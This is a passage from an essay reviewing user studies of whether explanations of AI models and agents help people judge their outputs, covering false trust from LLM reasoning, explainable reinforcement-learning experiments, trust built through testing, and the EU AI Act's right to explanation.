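The scoresheet also has no questions about how agents divide their work, share information or contribute to an outcome. For a system made of several modules, Winikoff and colleagues suggest either adding notes to one scoresheet or filling in one for each module. The two deadlocked loan agents could each have an excellent scoresheet even though neither agent could explain the deadlock. So far, only the scoresheet's creators have used it.

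### Persuaded or informed

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people recognise a language model's mistakes. They assigned 25 high-school graduates to each of five groups. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The participants had enough background to follow the explanations but mostly couldn't solve the problems.

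| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

The figures reported by Palod and colleagues don't support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the model's reasoning was persuasive but not informative. The full reasoning widened the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers as much as the arguments did, and people who saw it accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers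 that are wrong, was highest in the group without explanations, at 47.3 percent, compared with 40.9 to 43.9 percent in the others.

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they still accepted nearly half of them. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement over no explanation is about seven judgements and could easily be chance.

The study gives better evidence against relying on people's ratings of explanations. People rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, although another model wrote it after the AI had answered. They rated the full reasoning helpful in only 56.5 percent. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted more of the answers (87 percent, compared with 36 percent when they didn't) but judged fewer of them correctly (56 percent, compared with 67 percent).

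Other studies suggest that explanations can affect reliance without improving judgement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed an AI's predictions more often with a neutral explanation than without one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of reasoning that contained errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and people who missed the errors kept trusting the model.

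*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested citations that link a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis behind them. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate when the claims had citations. In another, they appeared to rate incorrect claims as less accurate when those had citations. Citations may have helped because they let people check the claims, whereas most of the exam participants had no way to check an answer.

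An explanation of an agent could provide similar help. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* presents a method that divides a user's request into requirements and, at each step, compares what the agent treats as settled with the evidence in the log. In the museum example, one requirement is that the total covers 2025. The checker treats this as settled when it approves the total, but the only file in the log is from 2024, so the method should flag a mismatch. The museum's director could act on that without understanding how the agents work. However, in the evaluation, people and language models rated the explanations for qualities such as faithfulness and completeness, which doesn't show whether users would reject more bad results.

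### Different explanations of the same agent

A good test of whether agents need a different kind of explanation from models is to explain the same agent in several ways. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) did this with the video game Ms. Pac-Man in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to pursue four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people situations from the game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and asked which goal the agent had.

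| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent after a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People who saw the saliency map, a form of feature attribution, did no better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24 percent of those 188 were right. When the agent was trying to lose a life, the most common answer was that it was trying to eat dots. People gave the description of the next action and the video almost the same rating for understanding, although those who saw the video were right nearly twice as often.

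These results support the argument that people learn little about an agent's goal from an explanation of a single step. But the question was about long-term goals, so it favoured explanations that reached further ahead. Even the forecast of rewards did well only when the agent was trying to lose a life, the only goal with negative rewards. The video shows more of the agent's behaviour but doesn't give its reasons, so people still have to work out the goal themselves.

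An earlier experiment found a use for both kinds of explanation. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained an agent to play a simple strategy game and divided the value it expected from each action into types of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects from taking action a in situation s, and Q_c(s, a) is the part from reward type c. Suppose one attack has an expected value of 120 for damage to enemies and −30 for damage to allies, while another has values of 70 and 0. The totals are 90 and 70, so the agent chooses the first attack. Bars showing the separate values would reveal that this choice trades some harm to allies for more damage to enemies.

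The 124 participants saw these bars, saliency maps, both or neither, then described how the agent made decisions. Only the group with both did significantly better than the group with neither. All eight people who noticed that the agent overestimated the danger of harming its allies had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. The saliency maps, a form of feature attribution, therefore seem to have helped too, even though the bars came closer to giving the agent's reasons.

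Saliency maps did less well in other studies. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), they were no better than plain screenshots at helping people predict what an agent would do. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that breaking down an agent's expected rewards substantially improved people's understanding, whereas saliency maps had added little in an earlier study.

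*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared explanations of a system that estimates house prices. People who saw the importance of each feature were no more likely to let the AI make the estimate than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw counterfactuals with ranges of values relied on the AI more, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features of the house. Relying on the AI more is an improvement only if its estimates are better than the person's own.

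None of these experiments compared feature attribution with an explanation based on an agent's beliefs, goals and plans, and none involved a team of agents. The experiments support the idea that people need to know more than which inputs mattered, but they don't show which agent-level explanation is best.

### Why the claim about trust remains unproven

Studies that explained agents' decisions or teamwork give little support to the claim that trust depends on such explanations. People who had read explanations first trusted self-driving cars only slightly more than others did, and neither the summaries of robot teams nor the explanations Winikoff tested significantly increased trust over the alternative.

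These studies provide even less evidence about warranted trust, because they didn't compare trust in a reliable system with trust in a faulty one. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, which Winikoff counts in their favour because the system was trustworthy. If the search-and-rescue drone had been faulty, the same increase would have been harmful.

A better experiment would have people supervise either a reliable robot team or a faulty one, with or without explanations. Its main measure would be how much the explanations widened the gap in reliance between the two teams. If people follow advice about 70 percent of the time, the experiment would need roughly 660 independent decisions in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point widening. Most of the studies described here are much smaller.

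Language models could supply more answers cheaply, but they may not respond to explanations as people do. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) used them in place of people to repeat earlier studies. In one text-classification task, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could improve their performance only slightly. Their results on that task therefore can't show how people who don't already know the answer would use the advice.

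### What else trust rests on

People can also come to trust an agent by working with it. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which collected data from 119 people, an agent designed to adapt to its partners achieved higher team scores than two alternatives, and people trusted it more than they trusted one of those alternatives. Some trust exists before people meet the agent. In Winikoff's study, general trust in technology correlated with trust in the pancake robot (0.52) and the drone (0.38).

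Testing can be a stronger reason for trust than a good explanation. If a rescue team completes 300 independent test missions without failing, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails in no more than about 1 percent of missions like those. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

If every victim in the drone's tests wore an orange jacket, its record is weak evidence that it can find victims in grey ones. An explanation that the drone looks for orange would reveal the problem, and engineers could confirm it with a few more tests. Explanations are therefore especially useful when conditions change, because they can help people judge whether a good record still applies.

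People need less trust if they can check an agent's work and stop it before it does harm. Some of the developers in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), who build multi-agent systems from language models, described transparency in these practical terms, mentioning diagrams of how agents interact, step-by-step traces for locating a problem, and tools that check facts or detect bias. The museum's director could prevent the mistake by requiring a person to check that each total is for the requested year before it is sent out, even if the planner never explained itself.

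### What the law requires

Someone who is refused a loan may want an explanation so they can challenge the decision, whether or not it makes them trust the bank. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has special rules for significant decisions that are fully automated, including a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part (see the online guide *EU AI Act Article 86*).

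*Article 86* of the Act gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

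It is less clear when people can use this right. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the date originally set for Article 86. But the EU has postponed the rules for the high-risk systems covered by the article, which will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), refers to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Organisations might argue that nobody can use the right until the postponed rules apply.

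Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention groups of agents, but the Act defines an AI system broadly enough that a team of agents run by one bank could probably count as a single system. The bank would then have to explain the team's role in a decision. But the article doesn't specify what makes an explanation meaningful, so a bank might try to satisfy it by listing the most important inputs without describing how its agents reached the result.

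The article also covers only decisions. If the two loan agents wait for each other indefinitely, the bank may not have made a decision for the applicant to ask about. If a broker's agent negotiates with agents from several lenders, the applicant may be able to ask each lender about its own refusal. But Article 86 doesn't clearly require anyone to explain how the agents' interaction left the applicant without a loan.
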